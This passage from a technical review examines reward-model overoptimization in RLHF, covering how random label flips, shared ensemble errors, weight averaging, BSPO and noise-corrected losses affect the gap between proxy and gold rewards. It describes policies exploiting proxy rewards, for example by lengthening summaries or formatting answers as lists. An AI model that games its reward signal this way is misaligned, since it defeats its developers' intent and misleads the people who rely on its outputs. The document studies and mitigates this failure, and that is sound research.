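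Label flips hardly changed how often the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat a single proxy. The ensemble's pick had the higher gold reward on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with flips, a difference of about one standard deviation across the five single proxies. If the flips did make the ensemble's average advantage much larger, they must have made the single proxies' mistakes worse rather than more common. That would fit the earlier explanation that flips cause a proxy to badly overrate a few unusual responses.

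Under PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted objectives reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of gold reward. With 25% of labels flipped, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop gold reward from declining during training, and it achieved much less gold reward as a result.

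The best penalty for the mean ensemble depended on label noise. Its final gold reward was highest with a penalty of 0.01 on clean labels and 0.1 when some labels were flipped. The best penalty for the other methods was 0.01 in both cases. Tuning a mean ensemble in a noise-free simulation would therefore set the penalty ten times too low for noisy labels.

Flips also make a given KL penalty stronger, because they shrink the proxy's scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured this shrinkage in reward models trained on human preference data with some labels swapped at random. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16% swaps for an 86-million-parameter model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. The uncertainty penalty gets weaker, because halving every score halves the mean but quarters the variance. This weakening may not matter much, since Coste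 and colleagues found that most reasonable values of the penalty's weight, λ, worked well.

They also repeated the main comparison with 35% of the labels flipped, and the ensembles still improved the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. So a cautious ensemble outperforms a single proxy at three noise levels, all with the same gold model and kind of noise.

### Why random flips could favour ensembles

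An ensemble can only correct errors that its members don't share. Suppose each member's error on a response has variance σ², and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from an error common to all k members. Then

error variance of the mean score = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (k − 1)/k

Averaging five members with fully independent errors leaves 20% of a single proxy's error variance. If 80% of the variance is shared, averaging leaves 84%. The shared part doesn't appear in the disagreement between members, so an uncertainty penalty can't correct for it.

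The earlier toy model shows how much this matters under strong optimization. In that model, 1% of responses are unfamiliar and of average quality, and 25% flips give their proxy scores an error with a standard deviation of 3. These are the gold rewards for best-of-1,024 with a single proxy and with ensembles of five:

| Errors on unfamiliar responses | Single proxy | Mean of five | Lowest of five |
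|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 2.97 | 3.24 |
| Half shared | 0.81 | 1.45 | 2.88 |
| Fully shared | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The middle row resembles the best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues. Between n = 256 and n = 1,024, the mean ensemble's gold reward falls from 2.13 to 1.45, while the worst-case ensemble's rises from 2.70 to 2.88. With the smaller errors assumed for clean labels, the mean ensemble would still be improving over this range. Ensembles will therefore look useful in a simulator whose errors belong in the top two rows and useless in one whose errors belong in the bottom row, even if a single proxy does equally badly in both.

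Random label flips seem to create the kind of error that ensembles can detect. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started small and nearly tripled when the policy optimized the mean score. With 25% of labels flipped, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. With the same flips but an uncertainty-weighted objective, it grew by only about 20%. So the flips made members disagree before the policy had changed, and optimizing the mean led the policy towards responses on which they disagreed more.

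Some of the damage from flips may not show up as disagreement, because all five members trained on the same flipped labels and could make the same mistakes by fitting them in the same way. The members disagree because training is partly random. One might fit a wrongly labelled poem by raising its scores for all poems, and another by raising its scores for any text with short lines. If each member had its own set of flips, they would presumably disagree more and the ensemble would look even better. Sharing the flips is more realistic, since developers usually train every member on the same labels.

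Flips could also increase the errors that ensemble members share. *Aligning to Illusions* found that the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% flips. When labels contain less information, every member might rely on the same easy cue, such as length. That would weaken the case that random flips make ensembles look more effective than they are. The evidence is limited, though, because labels with 50% flips contain no information about preferences, so the 0.39 figure doesn't show how large the effect is at 25%.

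### Human labels reveal errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles on human preferences and reached more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times. This let them compare two kinds of ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretrain ensemble starts from a different one.

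The proxies had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test pairs but diverged on optimized responses. Two proxies from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. In best-of-n tests on summaries of Reddit posts, judged by a larger T5 reward model, responses chosen by single 3-billion-parameter proxies beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for a finetune ensemble that averaged scores and 90% for a pretrain ensemble.

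Under PPO, the judge's scores eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single proxies, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the members were the smallest size. More varied members therefore helped, as the formula for shared errors would predict. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so its scores may have missed some failures. Scores from a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was prompted and not trained on these labels, showed more decline.

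Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that persisted even with pretrain ensembles. Summaries doubled in length when the policy optimized for summary quality. When it optimized for factual consistency, they became shorter and dropped numbers. In the dialogue task, about 50% of the policy's answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.

The lists are the most informative case because the annotators didn't favour them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The proxies must have come to prefer lists by extrapolating beyond their data in a similar way. Ensemble members can therefore share an error that systematic label error didn't cause, and cleaner labels wouldn't necessarily remove it.

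This example is weaker than it appears, because only three of the five members produced policies that used lists this heavily, and the plotted ensemble averaged the scores. A worst-case objective might have prevented this failure, since some members apparently didn't reward lists as much.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the worst-case objective and found it generally worse than the others, with the mean usually best or close to it. The best-of-n result with 25% flips was the opposite, as only the mean ensemble overoptimized. One reason may be that Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, or about 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 nats in the other study. The mean ensemble's weakness may appear only at higher n.

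Taking the lowest score can also make an ensemble behave like a single proxy. Preference labels only compare responses to the same prompt, so each proxy can have its own constant added to all its scores for that prompt. If one proxy's constant is 10 points below the others', its score is nearly always the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

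Their study doesn't isolate the effect of the noise level, because it also differs from the simulated study in its models, tasks, judges and optimization range, and because human labels contain random errors as well as systematic ones. It does show that ensemble members share errors that a policy can exploit. A simulator with random flips tests this part of the argument least.

Sample outputs from Coste and colleagues, who did use label flips, show a similar limit. The ensemble may have reduced repetition, but it didn't prevent a factual error. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the single-proxy PPO policy repeatedly outputs that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble doesn't repeat itself, but it places the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

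### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring a response with an ensemble of five proxies takes about five times the memory and computation of scoring it with one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the proxies' weights into a single model. The proxies come from the same pretrained model and train on the same preferences, but with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints. They need the shared pretraining because weights from unrelated networks generally can't be averaged into a working model.

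Weight averaging should also reduce the memorization of flipped labels. Suppose a proxy's response to a pattern depends on the product of two weights, one that detects the pattern and one that rewards it. Suppose also that only one of five members has memorized a flipped label this way, so both weights are 1 in that member and 0 in the others. Averaging the five scores leaves the pattern with a strength of 1/5, but averaging the weights first leaves it with 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25. If all five members had learned the pattern, it would keep its full strength either way. Weight averaging should therefore suppress errors specific to one training run but preserve biases common to all of them.

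Ramé and colleagues report this advantage for deliberately corrupted labels, and claim that ordinary score averaging "simply memorizes the corrupted samples". This is compatible with the idea that random flips favour ensembles, because they compared their method with averaging, not with ensembles that take the lowest score or penalize disagreement. Averaging was also the objective that failed under flips in the best-of-n experiments.

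In their reinforcement learning experiments, a policy trained with the weight-averaged proxy won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single proxy. Averaging more proxies raised the peak reward and delayed the decline, but the reward still fell eventually. The researchers also repeated this experiment with corrupted labels, which few mitigation studies do.

Later work has produced other ensembles that need little compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles in which one shared network feeds several small output layers, and reports that ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) protect better against reward hacking. This fits the results on pretraining, because members that share most of their network have fewer chances to make different mistakes. A test with randomly flipped labels might hide this weakness if each member's small trainable part fits the flips differently.

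### Detecting unfamiliar text instead of disagreement

Dai and colleagues tried behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), a method that doesn't need the proxies to disagree. Their reward model has a second output that predicts which token would come next in its training data. If the policy produces a token with a predicted probability below 1 in 10,000, training assigns a very low value to continuing from there. The policy can move far from its starting point as long as its text stays similar to the reward model's training data.

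When no labels were flipped, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO for all three proxy sizes, but four-member ensembles, both worst-case and uncertainty-weighted, still overoptimized. Responses grew almost to the maximum length with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble, as they did with a single proxy, but stayed shorter with the worst-case ensemble. The ensembles' overoptimization supports the idea that a disagreement penalty can miss errors that arise without random noise.

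Dai and colleagues then flipped 15% of the labels for their 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. Every method reached a lower gold reward, but BSPO still avoided the decline and did best. Its lead therefore held at one other noise level, for one proxy size. A 15% flip rate is also fairly mild, since by the earlier formula it leaves about half the information in each label, compared with a quarter at 25%.

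The researchers ran another noise-free experiment with 20,000 AlpacaFarm examples. Both the single proxy and the worst-case ensemble overoptimized earlier than in the main experiments, which they attribute to the smaller dataset. This result is also evidence against the earlier suggestion that Alpaca's instructions are too simple to show a decline without flipped labels, at least under PPO.

Dai and colleagues describe one further test as human evaluation, but GPT-4o stood in for the people. For this test they trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy directly on the UltraFeedback dataset and compared policies after 79 and 158 PPO steps. These are the win-rates against the starting policy:

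| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a single proxy | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with a worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ordering matches the simulated results, and the policy trained on the single proxy ends below where it started. But its rise at step 79 is less than one point, so the table is better evidence of eventual harm than of a rise followed by a fall. A language model also supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so the test doesn't show how BSPO performs with noise in human labels.

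### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

If the flip rate is known, researchers can build it into the proxy's training. Let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss for label y, and ℓ(ȳ) the loss if the label were reversed. For a flip rate ε, the corrected loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(y) − ε ℓ(ȳ)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, suppose A is the correct label. The annotator records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. In the average of the corrected loss over these two cases, the terms in ℓ(B) cancel and the terms in ℓ(A) add up to

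[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(A) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(A)

because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. On average, the proxy trains as if the labels were clean.

If flips cause the decline, they more likely do so by removing information from the labels than by shrinking the proxy's scores. This correction removes the bias that shrinks the scores, but no loss function can restore lost information, so the decline would probably remain. At a 25% flip rate, the corrected loss is 1.5 ℓ(y) − 0.5 ℓ(ȳ). When the proxy scores two responses equally, each label, right or wrong, then pushes their scores apart twice as hard as it would under the uncorrected loss. The signal and the random variation both double, so each label carries no more information than before.

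The correction could even make rare responses more dangerous. With the logistic loss and a 25% flip rate, it simplifies to

ℓ(Δ) − Δ/2

where Δ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. The ordinary loss pushes less and less as Δ grows, down to 0.05 at Δ = 3. The corrected loss still pushes with a strength of 0.55 there and never drops below 0.5. A lone flipped label, like the one on the poem in the earlier example, would therefore distort the proxy's scores even faster.

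A gentler version puts the flips into the predicted label probability:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)]

If the proxy already scores the labelled loser 3 points above the labelled winner, this loss corrects it with a strength of only 0.08, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary loss. Labels that contradict a well-supported preference therefore have little effect on the proxy. But the loss doesn't help identify a wrong label when it is the only one for an unusual response, so it should reduce memorization of flipped labels more than uncertainty about rare text.

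An experiment that trained proxies with each loss on flipped labels, then tracked the gold reward under strong optimization, would show whether corrected losses remove the decline. No experiment discussed here does this, so the answer is unknown. Even if a corrected loss failed to remove the decline, the flips could still be causing harm by reducing the information in the labels.

Existing tests of related methods mostly measure something else. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference hurt a reward model's performance on test data, and that reversing those labels helped. It favored reversing labels and label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a less certain one, over standard noise corrections, because those usually assume that noise doesn't depend on the example. *B-Pref* (2021) tested label smoothing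 in reinforcement learning, with a simulated teacher that made mistakes about how well a simulated body walked, and found only marginal gains. That task is very different from judging text, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a small change to the labels.

Pan and colleagues make the same objection to assuming uniform noise. Their method drops training examples whose labels don't fit those of similar examples. This should work well for isolated flips, but if annotators make the same mistake about a whole class of responses, the wrong labels will match each other and stay in the data. Simulations with uniform flips therefore overstate the benefits of noise corrections, much as they do for ensembles, because the simulated errors have exactly the form that the method assumes.

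The newest studies that vary the flip rate modify direct preference optimization (DPO). *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts the weight of a comparison only if the model contradicts its label. With 10–30% of labels flipped, a judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Undoing the added flips can't fully explain this, since undoing all of them would only restore the clean labels. The method may also have corrected errors in the original data, or helped in some way unrelated to noise.

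According to that study's theory, such methods can reliably identify individual flipped labels from one label per comparison only when the two responses differ in reward by more than roughly log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons that is about 9, a difference at which annotators choose the better response 99.99% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives weights that would give noisy labels the same best solution as clean ones, but its method has to learn an approximation to them during training. Neither method has a separate proxy to optimize against, so the results don't show what would happen to the decline under best-of-n or PPO.

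### Which rankings hold at more than one noise level?

| Comparison | Labels tested | Does the ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble beats a single proxy (Coste and colleagues) | 0%, 25% and 35% flips | Yes |
| Mean ensemble avoids overoptimization as well as the other ensembles do, under best-of-n (Coste and colleagues) | 0% and 25% flips | No, it fails at 25% |
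| BSPO beats a single proxy and ensembles under PPO (Dai and colleagues) | 0% and 15% flips | Yes, though only one proxy size had flips |
| Weight averaging beats score averaging (Ramé and colleagues) | Original and corrupted labels | Reportedly yes |
| A single proxy needs a KL penalty 20 times larger than a cautious ensemble does (Coste and colleagues) | 25% flips | Tested at one level |
| Pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Human labels | Tested at one level |

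The conclusion in the first row is the most secure, but it compares ensembles with the weakest alternative. The second row matters more to someone choosing between ensembles, because someone using a noise-free simulator would conclude that averaging is good enough under best-of-n. The choice between best-of-n and PPO may also depend on the noise, since the better method differed between AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 and noisy simulators.

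These rankings also assume that developers collect all their labels before optimization begins. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained the reward model on fresh labels. Retraining would train every ensemble member on the policy's latest responses, which could remove some of the shared errors that ensembles miss. But each round would also introduce new random errors, and a cautious ensemble might still be worth using if there were few labels per round.

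## How does label noise change the growth of the gap under stronger optimization?

Random label noise probably makes the proxy–gold gap grow faster, but none of the four main studies measures how much faster. Aouad and colleagues came closest in a 2026 experiment, finding that the best gold reward a proxy can deliver rises slowly with the number of labels, and follows much the same curve when noise reverses a third of them. That result concerns the peak, so the evidence on how noise affects the gap beyond it is still mostly theoretical.

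### Clean and noisy labels at up to 300,000 comparisons

The gold model in this experiment is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The smallest training set covers two prompts and the largest all 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

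In the clean arm, the response with the higher gold score is always labeled as preferred. In the noisy arm, Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1 reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. A pair whose gold scores differ by about 0.7 has that probability of being reversed, so many of the pairs must have been close. The noisy arm includes only the two smaller proxies. They started from the same weights as their clean counterparts and were trained on the same comparisons in the same order, so only the labels differ.

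To test the proxies, the researchers generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They ran best-of-n with every proxy at many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also used exponential tilting, which gives each response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they didn't train a policy.

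### How much gold reward can M comparisons buy?

According to the law that Aouad and colleagues propose, the achievable gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The limit from K follows from a general property of KL divergence. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or 4σ at 8 nats.

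The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because they involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of those 2M responses could do no better than pick the best one. The best of m draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain can't exceed about σ√(2 log 2M). The full theorem also accounts for the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which lowers this limit.

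The proof also shows that a policy can come close to the limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and reveals their full ranking, so the policy can find the best one. Because log √(2M) is half of log 2M, its gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2 but grows with M in the same way.

The same form holds with Bradley–Terry noise. Random errors add no information about the rewards, so they can't raise the upper limit. They also average out when the policy ranks responses by their share of wins.

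The theorem is weak evidence about realistic datasets, though. If the noise scale β equals σ, the proof's bound on the reward lost to noise doesn't drop below one standard deviation until M reaches about 10⁷⁰. The true loss is surely much smaller. With 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses could be compared with the other 773, which would determine its share of wins to within one or two percentage points. But the evidence for datasets of this size has to come from the experiment.

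### The peak rises slowly with or without noise

Aouad and colleagues fitted a + b√(log M) to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies in each setting. These are the R² values under best-of-n, where R² is the share of the variation that the formula accounts for:

| Proxy size | Clean labels | 33.6% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7B | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4B | 0.972 | Not tested |

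Exponential tilting gave an R² of 0.97–0.99 with clean labels and about 0.95 with noisy ones. A straight line in M fit far worse, with an R² of around 0.5.

These values don't show how much the noise lowers gold reward. Each arm has its own a and b, so noise could halve b and leave R² unchanged. The researchers don't list a or b.

The square root is also uncertain. Plain log M fits almost as well, and slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels (0.954). If the two curves are rescaled to match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ between those points by more than about 4% of the total rise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the peak grows slowly with M, but not that the exact formula is right. It also tests only the log M half of the law, since the researchers picked the best n for each proxy instead of fixing K.

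Taken at face value, the law implies that flips do little harm at the peak. By the earlier estimate, flipping 25% of 10,000 labels leaves about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. That would lower the upper limit on the gain by only 7%. The largest useful KL divergence would fall by 0.7 to 1.4 nats, so the largest useful n would shrink by a factor of two to four. These figures are rough because the estimate is for uniform flips, while the theorem is for Bradley–Terry noise.

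Beyond that budget, the law predicts a plateau rather than a decline, because it describes the best possible use of the labels. A proxy that assigned posterior means would never make the gold reward fall on average. Ordinary proxies don't assign posterior means, so the gold reward may decline, but the law doesn't predict by how much.

The experiment doesn't settle this question, which the theory leaves open. Aouad and colleagues plot the full gold and proxy curves for four clean and four noisy proxies, but they give no numbers for where the gold reward peaks or how far it then falls. A small fall would also be hard to measure. With 8,192 responses per prompt, best-of-8,192 has only one possible pick for each prompt, so the last point on a curve averages just 128 responses. If the gold rewards of those picks have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.09.

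The cutoff at n = 8,192 could also distort the comparison of peaks. If a clean proxy was still improving at that point, its recorded peak is too low, and the difference between the clean and noisy arms understates how far label noise lowers the peak.

### An earlier peak doesn't identify the cause

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and β is a coefficient unrelated to the Bradley–Terry noise scale. Under this formula, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), then declines. If noise doubled β and left α unchanged, the peak gain would be half as large and would occur at a quarter of the KL divergence.

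The table shows what this could look like. The coefficients are invented for illustration.

| | α = 1, β = 1/6 | β doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 9 nats | 2.25 nats | 2.25 nats |
| n at the peak | 22,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Gain at n = 1,024 | 1.45 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

With the original coefficients, the gold reward is still rising at n = 1,024, so a researcher who stopped there would report no overoptimization. Doubling β makes the gold reward start falling within the tested range, as the label flips did in the earlier toy model.

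Halving α moves the peak as far as doubling β does, because the peak's location depends only on the ratio of α to β. Noise could plausibly change either coefficient. Evenly spread errors make selection less effective from the start, which lowers α. Larger errors on unfamiliar responses do more damage as optimization continues, which raises β. A researcher therefore can't tell from a shift in the peak alone which coefficient changed.

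The growth of the gap is more informative. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line didn't fit it closely. If the proxy reward is s·d, then

gap = (s − α)d + βd²

Lowering α increases the part of the gap proportional to d, while raising β increases the part proportional to d², the KL divergence. Between n = 25 and n = 1,024, the first part grows 1.6-fold and the second 2.6-fold.

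Measuring how label noise changes the gap's growth requires a common scale for the proxies. Label flips shrink a proxy's scores, which lowers s, so the raw gap could look smaller with noisy labels even if the policy's responses were worse.

None of the four studies fits β against the noise rate. Gao and colleagues fitted their coefficients for different proxy sizes and dataset sizes, all with clean labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* ran best-of-n with 0%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped, but compared the curves without fitting the formula to them. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peaks. A 2024 study of methods without a separate proxy, discussed below, used human labels and didn't vary their noise.

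The answer would help developers decide whether to keep retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen under reinforcement learning if developers covered a distance d in k equal steps and trained a new proxy on fresh labels before each one:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single proxy, this adds βd log k to the gold reward. Retraining would offset much of the harm if noise mainly raises β, but not if it mainly lowers α. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which is optimistic for a developer with a fixed labelling budget. Splitting 10,000 noisy labels over four rounds leaves 2,500 for each proxy, which would probably make each one worse.

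### A missing decline may mean a short search

The studies also stopped at very different levels of optimization. By the best-of-n formula, the gain at a distance d is β(d − d*)² below its peak, where d* is the location of the peak. The gain has therefore fallen by a tenth at about 1.7 times the peak's KL divergence. The last column shows how early the gold reward must peak to fall that much within each study's range.

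| Study | Largest n | KL reached | Latest peak that allows a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 1,024 | 5.9 nats | n ≈ 80 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 8.0 nats | n ≈ 280 |
| *Reward Model Ensembles* | 12,500 | 8.4 nats | n ≈ 350 |
| Gao and colleagues | 60,000 | 10.0 nats | n ≈ 870 |

If a clean proxy's gold reward peaked at n = 500, only Gao and colleagues used a large enough n to see it lose a tenth of its gain. The other three studies could easily report that it never declined.

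AlpacaFarm's real limit is tighter, because a drop in win-rate must reach about 5 points to stand out clearly from sampling error. Suppose a policy gains 10 points at its peak and the win-rate follows the same formula. It would lose 5 of those points by n = 1,024 only if it peaked at about n = 20 or earlier. With human labels, best-of-n did best at around n = 16. AlpacaFarm's clean arms are therefore good evidence against a peak that early, but they can't rule out a later one. A steady decline would be easier to detect, so n = 20 isn't a strict cutoff.

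Each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses, so the compute needed for a longer search grows quickly. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Matching the 60,000 responses per prompt that Gao and colleagues used would have taken roughly 3,400 hours.

A late decline may not matter to someone who only uses best-of-16, but it matters for claims about what causes overoptimization. Researchers who stop an experiment early can conclude that there is no decline when it would have appeared under stronger optimization.

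### Human labels with a language-model judge

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained open Pythia models from 2023, with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 human comparisons from the summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. The paper describes no added label noise. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results against the dataset's own summaries.

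The win-rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The decline was worst for the smallest model, while the largest showed little or none under one of the three methods. When fitted to win-rate instead of gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is close to the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The fit therefore confirms the general shape but doesn't favour one formula over the other.

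This overoptimization occurred without injected noise, but the human labels already contained random errors, which could have lowered the win-rate. Consistent differences between the preferences of the human labelers and those of GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, could also have lowered it. The 2024 results can't separate these two explanations. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 arm avoided the mismatch between labeler and judge by using the same prompt for both.

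Rafailov and colleagues also show how conflicting labels could lead a policy to produce responses that are not in the training data. Suppose response A is labeled better than response B in one comparison and worse in another. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that produces each half the time minimizes it, but so does one that almost always produces a third response, C.

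Flipped labels can create such conflicts, but the problem can occur without them. A single label ranking A above B also constrains only their relative probabilities. When the researchers trained small networks on just one comparison, the networks still moved substantial probability to outputs outside the data. So in this toy example, missing data is enough to cause the failure.

### Would cleaner labels remove the gap?

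If random errors drive the gap, label noise should act like a loss of data. Cleaning the labels or collecting more of them would then move the peak to a higher KL divergence, and a large noisy dataset could match a smaller clean one. AlpacaFarm's ablation supports this, since only the arms with added label flips declined. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues also supports it, since the peak gold reward kept growing with M even though a third of the labels were wrong.

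Alternatively, the gap could arise because the proxy lacks the capacity to learn the gold reward, or because the labels contain systematic errors. In the first case, much of the gap would remain even with clean labels, and in the second, it would remain after random errors were removed. Results differ with model size in ways that label noise alone can't explain, which suggests that capacity plays a role. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a lower β when trained on the same number of clean labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model's implied rewards followed response length much more closely than those of the larger models, although all learned from the same human labels.

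But capacity didn't obviously limit the peak in the 2026 experiment. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy stayed close to the fitted curve up to 300,000 clean comparisons, with no clear sign of levelling off. That analysis doesn't cover how steeply the gold reward falls after the peak, which capacity could still affect.

Declines occur even with clean labels, so random noise isn't necessary for them, but AlpacaFarm's ablation shows that it can make a decline start earlier. Most plausibly, a finite dataset and an imperfect proxy create the gap, and random noise makes it open sooner. If so, cleaner labels would delay the gap but not remove it.

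Systematic error is harder to assess, because the gold-model experiments exclude it by design, but it would behave differently. Suppose the gold reward follows a bell curve with variance 1, and annotators consistently add an unrelated bias with variance 0.25. With unlimited labels, the proxy learns exactly the sum of the gold reward and the bias.

| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
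| Best-of-16 | 1.98 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-1024 | 3.63 | 2.91 | 0.73 |

The gap nearly doubles while the gold reward keeps rising. No random errors remain, so neither more labels nor more consistent annotators would shrink this gap.
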